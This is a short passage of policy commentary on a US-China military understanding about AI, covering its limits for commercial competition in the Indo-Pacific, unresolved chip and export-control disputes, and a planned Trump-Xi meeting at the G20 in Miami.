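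None of this limits competition for customers in the Indo-Pacific. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved after Shenzhen. On the same day, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

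A promise about weapons does not protect a health ministry that buys a chatbot. The understanding may still make it slightly easier for governments in the region to work with both the United States and China, because Washington can less easily object to their talks with Beijing about AI while it holds its own. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
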